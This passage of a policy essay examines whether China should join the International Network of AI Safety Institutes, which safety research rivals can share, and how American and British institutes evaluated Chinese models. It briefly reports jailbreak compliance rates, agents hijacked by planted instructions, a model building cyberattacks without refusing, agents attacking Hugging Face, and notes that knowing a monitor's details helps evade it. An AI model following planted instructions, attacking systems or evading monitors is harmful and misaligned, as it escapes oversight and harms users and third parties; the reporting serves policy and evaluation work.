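This matters less than it might, because many Chinese models are open-weight and any member can test them without China's help. That could change. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account by four analysts of the annual AI conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin notes press reports that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. However, the heads of Chinese laboratories told him they felt no pressure to stop releasing them. If Beijing does restrict them, foreign institutes will need a Chinese partner much more than they do now.

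Admission might also keep testing standards from diverging. The Network has its guidance, while Chinese institutes are developing their own benchmarks and a "maturity model" for grading how well a developer handles safety. If the two sets of methods diverge, developers in both markets will have to satisfy both, and a reassuring result from one side will mean little to the other.

The best reply is that methods already spread without membership. The Shanghai laboratory used Inspect without being a member of the Network, and the 17 companies' commitments closely follow those agreed in Seoul. Singer and colleagues conclude that safety ideas can spread through national institutions when they suit the national interest, and that this may last longer than a formal international framework. I find this fairly persuasive for methods.

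Chinese testers can follow the Network's guidance, but they have no part in writing it, and its members do not routinely see the results of Chinese tests.

Supporters also hope joint testing would build trust. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told the July 2026 meeting that trust comes from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. A sceptic could answer that cooperation on harmless tests is little evidence of how either side would behave if it found something alarming. Graylin accepts that Beijing would give up little under such arrangements, but he thinks a jointly recognised set of tests would still be worthwhile because each side would have something new to check.

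### What could go wrong

Opponents worry most about leaks because, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) warns, safety work can also help a competitor. Elicitation is the obvious example in testing, since a method that brings out a model's hidden abilities for a tester can do the same for a developer.

However, members do not use the Network to share their most sensitive material. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published in November 2024 just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models, because even some core members might not be suitable recipients. They suggested that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange methods for testing national security risks. The Canadian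 institute has since argued for "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. A Chinese member would therefore see less than opponents tend to assume, though it might still learn a good deal from conversation, since specialists who meet often will discuss what they tried and what worked.

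The objection about candour is harder to answer. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Chinese officials concealed cases in Beijing until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed them. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded another doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. China belonged to the World Health Organization both times, so membership did not make its officials open. Air Street Press adds that China still violates commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

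The best reply also comes from the Covid-19 case. The first public genome of the virus came from a Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, who let an Australian colleague release it without waiting for official approval. Contact between scientists made public what the government had not released. But the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day, so a foreign institute could not count on such contacts in a crisis. It would do better to rely on Chinese results that it can check itself, which it can do for an open-weight model by running the test again.

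It is also unclear which organization would represent China. Paul Triolo, another of the four analysts, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in the country. But it develops its own models, receives government support and has commercial interests, and he found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. The American and British institutes have also depended on voluntary access, but they do not have the same conflict of interest, because neither builds models that compete with the ones it tests.

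Even a sincere Chinese delegation might not speak for its government. Graylin's contacts said regulators mostly understand safety as control of information, and that laboratories pay little attention to losing control of AI. Triolo thinks this is starting to change, and took Xi's remarks on safety at the conference as a sign. Both could be right, since the experts who lead CnAISDA have warned about catastrophic risks for years but remain a minority in Chinese AI policy.

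Finally, existing members might become less frank. Companies may not volunteer for tests if they expect a rival's institute to see the results, and governments may stop bringing up weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Members could discuss such matters in smaller groups, as they probably do already. But the more they move into private meetings, the less countries such as China and Kenya would gain from belonging to the Network.

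The risks that information will leak and that members will speak less frankly are therefore mostly reasons to limit what a Chinese participant sees. Doubts about China's candour and its lack of a counterpart institute are reasons not to give it full membership, because it would then help decide how others test their models without being able to vouch for tests done in China.

### A place below full membership

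Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership, partly to avoid an all-or-nothing decision about China:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent | Vote, lead working groups and see all shared resources | Take part in all activities, help run the Network and lead working groups |
| Associate member | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, see selected resources and observe decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
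| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Join specific working groups or projects and see selected resources | Give expert advice, contribute to projects and support public engagement |

The associate tier is usually meant for countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, and China's is not. Adan and colleagues would also use the tier for countries that do significant work but that core members hesitate to work with closely, because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons.

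They list information that institutes could share at very low risk, including how a country set up its institute, which models to test and for what, the software for running tests, and what counts as an AI incident. They do not specify which resources an associate could see, but these would probably exclude the architecture of a model under test, the techniques that brought out its most dangerous abilities, and results relevant to national security.

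Some of the low-risk material has become public since 2024. The Network's guidance includes advice on elicitation, which suggests that its members consider general advice safe to publish, though not necessarily the specific tools and prompts that worked on a particular model. China would therefore gain little from reading an associate's documents. It would gain more from helping to write them, especially as the Network turns to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because members do not yet agree on how to test them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also leaves open what testers should share at all.

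The proposal is just as vague about an associate's duties, which would need to be more precise for China. The Network could ask for test results from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT in a common format, with enough detail for another institute to repeat the tests on an open-weight model. Members could then check the results themselves, and China would have to contribute something in return for its seat. CnAISDA could not do this work without staff, so the duty would fall on the bodies that formed it.

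Adan and colleagues suggest an alternative: leave the Chinese government out and admit particular institutes or scientists as observers. Their candidates include the scientists Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. These observers could join narrow, fixed-term projects. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, and the members would know more when they next had to decide on Chinese participation.

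The proposal predates CnAISDA, which now claims to represent China in such contacts. Beijing might object if the Network chose its own Chinese partners and ignored the official one. The Network could avoid this by inviting CnAISDA to a project and asking it to send experts from whichever member does the relevant work.

American law would complicate even that, because the United States put BAAI on the Entity List in March 2025. BAAI is one of the best-connected Chinese institutions in this field, and the safety forum at its annual conference has featured foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI, so cautious institutes will probably avoid some contact that is allowed.

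### Would Beijing accept a lower rank?

China has accepted partial access before. It attended the Bletchley Park summit but not every session, and its scientists went to San Francisco even though China was not a member of the network. But nobody formally ranked China below Kenya or Singapore on either occasion. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that Beijing had reason to fear the embarrassment of building an institute on a Western model to join a Western-led group, only to be refused.

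Chinese institutions have since become more insistent on equality. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies called for all countries to take part equally in AI research and governance, and opposed "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. A few weeks earlier, their parent association had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its restriction lists, and the priorities he ranked did not include a seat in the Network.

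China also now has its own organisation, WAICO. In November 2026 its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China has less reason to accept a junior place in another body while it is recruiting members for its own.

Washington is no more likely to offer one. The American warning against joining both camps, still a draft in August 2026, was meant for 35 countries, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Sending that warning while welcoming China into the Network would be awkward. When Adan and colleagues wrote, the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members, so American opposition would probably keep China out.

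It therefore seems unlikely that the Network would offer China associate membership or that Beijing would accept it. Observer status on a single project looks more likely, because Beijing could send experts without China itself taking a rank in the Network. Graylin also suggests that Western governments seek observer status at WAICO, and the two sides could exchange observers on the same terms. The exchange would be uneven at first, because the Network already tests models and WAICO has barely begun to operate.

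## What safety research can rivals share at acceptable risk?

Bucknall and colleagues judged four areas of safety research against four risks and concluded that rivals can cooperate on two of them with little risk. Governments and scientists can develop ways to check claims about AI systems, and agree on written procedures for handling those systems, without revealing much sensitive information. Sharing computing facilities and tests for dangerous capabilities is riskier. The study didn't examine benefits, so a government would still have to decide what each kind of sharing is worth to it.

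Scientists who want to work with partners in a rival country already face official checks, which may include looking into the partner's military links, consulting sanctions lists and finding out whether export controls cover the subject. These checks mostly help scientists choose a partner. They are less useful for deciding whether a particular kind of AI research is safe to share with a partner who passes them, a gap that Bucknall and colleagues wanted to fill.

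### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Joint research can make AI more capable everywhere. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory the American company set up in China in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the whole field. That was ordinary AI research, but safety research can have the same side effect. A government will object if it wanted the new ability only for itself, or if it thinks nobody should have it.

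A joint project may also benefit mainly the rival. This worries the leading state most, because its partner can learn from the staff and computers the leader brings as well as from the results. The United States and China might therefore judge the same project quite differently.

Cooperation can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers need to know a good deal about a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it, and few governments would want a rival to know where that infrastructure is weak.

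Finally, a partner may intend harm from the start. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use. It could also use computing power meant for safety experiments to build something dangerous.

Governments have long experience of guarding against espionage and sabotage in sensitive fields. In AI, it is harder to keep a rival from gaining capabilities, because those gains can come from the safety research itself.

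### How safety work makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text. People look at pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer in each pair. The developer then trains a second model to predict these choices and uses the second model's scores to adjust the first model until its answers score higher.

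Training a model on human preferences makes its answers more honest and harmless if people prefer such answers. But people also prefer answers that are correct, clear and relevant, so the same training makes the model more useful. A developer therefore cannot share the method for preventing harm without also sharing a way to improve the product.

*Safe RLHF*, the paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite on this method, comes from a team at Peking University, so it is too late to keep the method from China.

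Elicitation has had a similar effect. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when the prompt told them to "think step by step", and developers have since added this instruction to the standing instructions of some models.

Safety work can also make a model fit for use without making it cleverer. Suppose few companies will buy an AI agent because it sometimes deletes files that its user wants to keep. If a safety technique stops the deletions, both companies and armies can put the agent to work.

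### Four areas of research

Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking a claim about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it. A verifier might check how much computing power a developer used to train a model, or whether the developer used the data it named. Verification is narrower than evaluation, in which testers try to discover something they don't know about a model. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification methods for nuclear weapons in the Joint Verification Experiment.

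Protocols are written procedures and good practices. They include frameworks in which developers set limits on risk, common definitions of an AI incident, and standards for protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters). Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of the scientific evidence as protocols.

Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use. The British testing software Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, are modest examples. A more ambitious example would be a shared computing centre for safety experiments, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Infrastructure also includes systems that monitor a model while it is in use.

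Cooperation on evaluations ranges from writing benchmarks together to testing a model together. It can also include experiments that measure how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task.

Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of cooperation in each area as follows:

| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | More capable rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
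| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk is that states or companies will use standard-setting to promote their own interests, as some have done before.

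Verification does nearly as well because the partners can choose in advance which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but the aircraft could carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Each government therefore knew roughly how much it would reveal before the first flight.

Putting verification into practice still carries some risk. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also see how its owners protect it. A partner that helps build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest building such tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

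Infrastructure and evaluations are riskier to share because the same computers and software can serve almost any purpose, and some evaluations draw on closely guarded knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

The differences between the areas are less certain than the table suggests. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and none is higher than moderate. Verification is rated only half a step lower than evaluations on three risks and the same on the fourth. Its ratings are low partly because Bucknall and colleagues assume that partners will avoid its most sensitive parts. Partners could also avoid most of the sensitive knowledge in evaluations if they tested whether models produce false or biased statements and left out weapons. The choice of topic within an area may therefore matter more than the choice of area.

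Protocols also look safe to share partly because partners learn so little from them, but they are useful in other ways. For example, two governments can adopt the same definition of an AI incident without revealing any secrets, and each can then understand the other's reports.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are the closest precedent for sharing a safety technology with a rival. By the early 1960s the United States worried that a terrorist might steal one of its nuclear weapons, that an officer might lose his mind and set one off, or that an ally holding American weapons under a joint arrangement might use them for its own purposes. The links were meant to block detonation unless someone with the proper authority released the weapon.

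The United States shared the basic design of its nuclear weapons locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, because an unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a nuclear war just as an American one could. American experts did not have to share everything about the locks, and few details of how they work have become public.

This was safe because the United States benefited when its rival used the technology and could explain it without giving away anything sensitive. A lock also did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful. But safety and capability were perhaps not fully separate even in the nuclear case, because locks may have made Soviet commanders more comfortable about keeping warheads ready, much as a safety technique can make a company more willing to release a model.

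Several AI methods meet the first condition, because a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built it, but fewer meet the second.

Standards for protecting model weights most resemble the nuclear locks, since both are meant to keep something dangerous out of the wrong hands. Governments could agree on what good protection requires while each company kept its own arrangements secret, as countries already do with international standards for encryption. But the locks did not stop the United States from doing anything it wanted, whereas better protection for Chinese models would keep out American spies as well as terrorists. Washington would have to care more about stopping the terrorists than about preserving its own access. Such standards would also do nothing for open-weight models, which include many of the best Chinese ones.

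Methods for stopping an AI system from copying itself or escaping human control do well on the first condition. On the second, researchers can probably share the general design of a monitoring system safely, but sharing the details is riskier because someone who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can evade it more easily.

Tests for whether a model can help build a biological weapon fail the second condition. Each country would be safer if the other ran good tests, but the questions and correct answers are dangerous. Institutes could still agree that developers should test for this danger and take specific steps if a model fails, without exchanging the questions.

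The precedent is also difficult to apply because a simple lock can be explained on paper, while many AI methods depend on practical know-how that engineers pick up by working together. The more contact a method requires, the more chances there are for other knowledge to pass between the partners.

### What scientists already share

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on AI safety without waiting for governments to settle these questions. The co-authorship figures that put China first among the Americans' foreign partners in the field come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research data project. The series ends in 2022 because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete figures for the next two years, so it misses most of the period in which governments began to treat AI as a matter of national security. It also counts a paper once for each foreign country among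 its authors, whatever the paper contains, so it measures contact more than how much sensitive knowledge the authors shared.

*Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists four dialogues, held in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* records that the signatories of the statements include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Andrew Yao.

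In 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing they proposed red lines, including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice they proposed that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross such lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the same meeting, also called for research into independent verification.

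The Venice proposal fits the low-risk end of Bucknall and colleagues' table fairly well. Each government would examine its own companies, so neither Chinese nor American officials would need access to the other country's models. But neither government would know whether the other's examination was any good, so the scientists also wanted verification.

A larger group of experts has agreed on what safety researchers should work on. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, drew on over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Another meeting in May 2026 resulted in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors, who all took part as individuals, include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as staff from the British, Japanese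 and South Korean institutes and from CAICT, the Chinese think tank. The list includes nobody from DeepSeek or from CAISI, the American institute.

The 2026 edition sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. The organisers added the last as a separate heading because prevention alone had not stopped a growing number of incidents. Some of the priorities would pass the test of the nuclear locks, such as finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. Every country is safer if others do this, and researchers can explain the technique in general terms. They would have to be more careful with the list of what to remove, because it might guide someone who wanted to build a weapon.

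The Consensus claims that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". This is more optimistic than Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites. It is also not independent support for their view, because Bucknall, Siddiqui, Mindermann and Bengio worked on both documents. They may well be right, but a sceptical official would want confirmation from people who worked on neither.

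Scientists from both blocs have also continued the International AI Safety Report series, which began with an interim edition in 2024. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write that edition and the next. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, according to the chair's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts, rather than the governments, decided its content.

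The International AI Safety Report 2026 came out on 3 February 2026 and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This makes it easier for rival governments to support, since they can accept a finding without accepting anyone's view of how to respond. But a government can also endorse the report without changing what it does.

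### Has any of this changed what governments and developers do?

It is hard to show that it has. These texts are not binding, and for most of the changes that followed them, other events are at least as good an explanation.

The creation of CnAISDA is probably the best candidate for a result of the dialogue. It came five months after the scientists in Venice urged governments to encourage AI safety institutes, and Yao, who had signed the Venice statement, is a dean at two of CnAISDA's founding members. But Chinese groups were competing to become the national institute, so China might easily have created it without the dialogue.

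The incident channel is a weaker candidate. The Venice statement called for incident reporting two years before Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their channel. But in between, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which probably influenced the two governments more than a statement by scientists did.

The meetings are most likely to influence developers through the people who attend. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Their organisations published a joint framework for managing frontier risks a year earlier. People in such positions can apply what they learn abroad, but nobody has shown that the meetings changed the framework.

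Some evidence also suggests that governments do not fully adopt scientists' priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before an international AI dialogue in 2026. Governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The American delegate spoke mainly about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

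The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 Consensus states that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. If so, those developers lacked a strong enough reason to use those methods. More joint research would not have given them one, which is another reason to expect little from shared research alone.

### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

To be worth discussing, a topic must matter to both governments as well as carry low risk. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for topics that matter to both in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read laws, government standards and company papers in the original languages, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people.

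The researchers labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each one mentioned. Two of them then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled their own disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if nearly all the material pointed the same way, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different views or emphases.

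| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
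| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure rules; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot projects |

The two sides overlap most on subjects that are useful but unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities are only in the middle group, partly because the two sides understood them differently. American documents focused on whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. CAICT tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but at first classed it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee added the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons to a draft in 2024, but removed it from a later one.

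Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents behind these findings in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that American policy on standards and export controls has been steadier than its language on safety. Their argument is reasonable, but an American official today would not necessarily agree with everything in the "strong" row.

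They recommend four kinds of talks:

- Governments would discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, and how to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals.
- Standards experts would discuss reliability and similar qualities of commercial products, and leave national security out.
- Companies would work on marking AI-generated content, perhaps by admitting Chinese firms to C2PA, an industry coalition that already does this.
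- Track-two groups would take up newer ideas, such as using AI to test other AI.

Talks about dangerous capabilities are compatible with the position of Bucknall and colleagues, who rate cooperation on evaluations as riskier than most, if governments discuss only protocols. Siddiqui was a lead author of both their paper and the one on the talks. Governments can agree on which dangers to test for and how bad a result must be before a developer has to stop, while each keeps its test methods private. Content marking is an easier choice, because both governments want it and it is among the less sensitive kinds of verification.

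Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the topics rivals agree on are not necessarily the ones where talks would do the most good. Two governments could spend years agreeing about reliable chatbots without discussing the dangers that made them want to talk. Siddiqui and colleagues ask future researchers to document cases in which dialogue succeeded or failed, which would also help with the question of conduct.

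### Can anyone hold the line between safety and capability?

A sceptic could accept most of this and still argue that safety research cannot be kept separate from capability research. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback was typical, because almost any method that makes a model do what its developer wants also makes the model more valuable. A rival that learns such a method will use it to improve both safety and capability.

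This argument has considerable merit. Reliability is among the subjects on which the United States and China agree most, but more reliable products are also more competitive. The Singapore AI Safety Institute even presents this connection as an advantage, since the Consensus describes progress on safer AI agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". An American official who wants to stay ahead of China could read the same sentence as a reason not to share the research.

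But the objection is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run does not improve the resulting model, and neither does a common definition of an incident. The low-risk end of the table therefore consists largely of work on checking and describing AI systems, with little on building them.

Where the line does blur, a better test is how much the rival gains beyond what it would have learned anyway. Chinese laboratories employ excellent researchers, who read the same papers as everyone else. An American laboratory that publishes a safety method has already given it to China, so a government that thinks the method too dangerous for a joint project should also object to its publication. Bucknall and colleagues add that some research may advance dangerous capabilities so much that a country should not do it even alone.

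A government may also decide that some gain for its rival is acceptable. If a technique makes a Chinese model much less likely to escape human control but also slightly easier to sell, the United States could still benefit overall from sharing it. That depends on how large each effect is, and for most techniques nobody has measured either.

The sceptic is more convincing about how the risks of sharing change over time. Telling a model to think step by step might have seemed harmless to share when researchers first tried it, but it turned out to be useful to developers. Bucknall and colleagues warn that precautions which seem adequate while a field is not sensitive may become inadequate later, citing nuclear research before governments made it secret. Governments can revise their rules when this happens, but they cannot take back what their scientists have already explained. That is a reason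 to be most cautious about new methods whose uses nobody yet understands well, and more relaxed about the many that have been public for years.

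## Can one set of evaluations serve developers in both blocs?

One set of evaluations could serve both blocs if it measures what models can do, for example in software or cyber operations. American and Chinese testers already share some methods, including the British testing software. Safeguards are harder to compare because testers access Chinese and American models in different ways. A common set should probably leave out political content, since the American and Chinese governments disagree about which answers are good.

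### What two institutes have to fix first

Suppose a model solves each task in a test with probability 0.4. An institute that allows one attempt per task will score it at about 40%. A second institute allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved if at least one succeeds. All five fail with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the model scores about 92%. If the second institute required at least three successes, the score would fall to about 32%.

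These scores are all correct, but they can't be compared directly. A better model, which solves each task with probability 0.6, would score 60% at the first institute and seem far behind the weaker model's 92% at the second. Nobody can convert one score into the other without more information, because a model that always solves the same 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 40% however often it tries. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, so institutes must either agree on the number of attempts or publish the result of every attempt.

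They also have to agree on how long an attempt may last. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes tests in which GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, succeeded half the time on cyber tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

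Two models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that one long simulated attack costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Token limits make sense for comparing how capable two models are, but a government that wants to know what criminals can afford might prefer to give each model the same budget.

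The version of the model and the wording of the prompt also matter. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI tested a compressed version of the Chinese model, because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also used the developer's recommended prompt for mathematics, which does little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

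The language of a test can greatly change its result. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An institute that tested it only in English would have called it relatively uncensored.

Testers can use the same questions and still get scores that are not comparable. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults for models to repair, tend to be lower than other testers'. It suspects the gap comes from differences in prompts, token limits and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps.

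Finally, the institutes need to say how they graded the answers and what the published number means. AISI reports an "average success rate" with five attempts per task. This probably means the share of attempts that succeeded, but a reader who took it for the share of tasks solved at least once would badly misjudge the models. Formal standards bodies can write down rules for grading and reporting once testers have learned which ones matter.

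### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The first evaluation, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

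DeepSeek did much worse on security. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

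Two months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in one cyber benchmark, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5, but it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows more about how the choice of tests affects results than about DeepSeek. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

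To turn scores into months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from psychology, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The testers use a statistical program to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then look up when American models first reached the same ability.

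CAISI converts these abilities into points, and a lead of 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The method can compare models that took partly different tests, but it gives each model a single ability score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at cyber tasks can get the same score as one that is average at both.

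In July 2026 CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), is on the Entity List. CAISI didn't need to deal with the company because it could download the model's weights and run them on its own servers. It found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability.

These are some of the scores from that evaluation, rounded to whole percentages:

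| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 39 | 32 | 48 | 71 |

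The Chinese models nearly match the American ones on public tests of science and mathematics, but fall well behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. One explanation is that the Chinese developers tuned their models to the public tests, or that the training data included the questions. But the Chinese models also trail GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on the cyber benchmark, which is public. Some of the difference may arise because PortBench is hard, while the public mathematics tests have become too easy to distinguish between the models.

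GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek had the year before. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked an agent built on it. The model also refused most requests that stated an openly malicious purpose. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks and stated no such purpose, it refused none of them.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

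AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. The institute also tested both in simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 got as far there as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than another model of about that age. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

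AISI thinks it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their full capabilities. It also treats the results from the simulated networks as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the study shows how the models compare with each other, but not how well they would do against a well-protected company.

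Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, although the leading open-weight models have lately been Chinese. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and got a similar figure for GLM-5.2.

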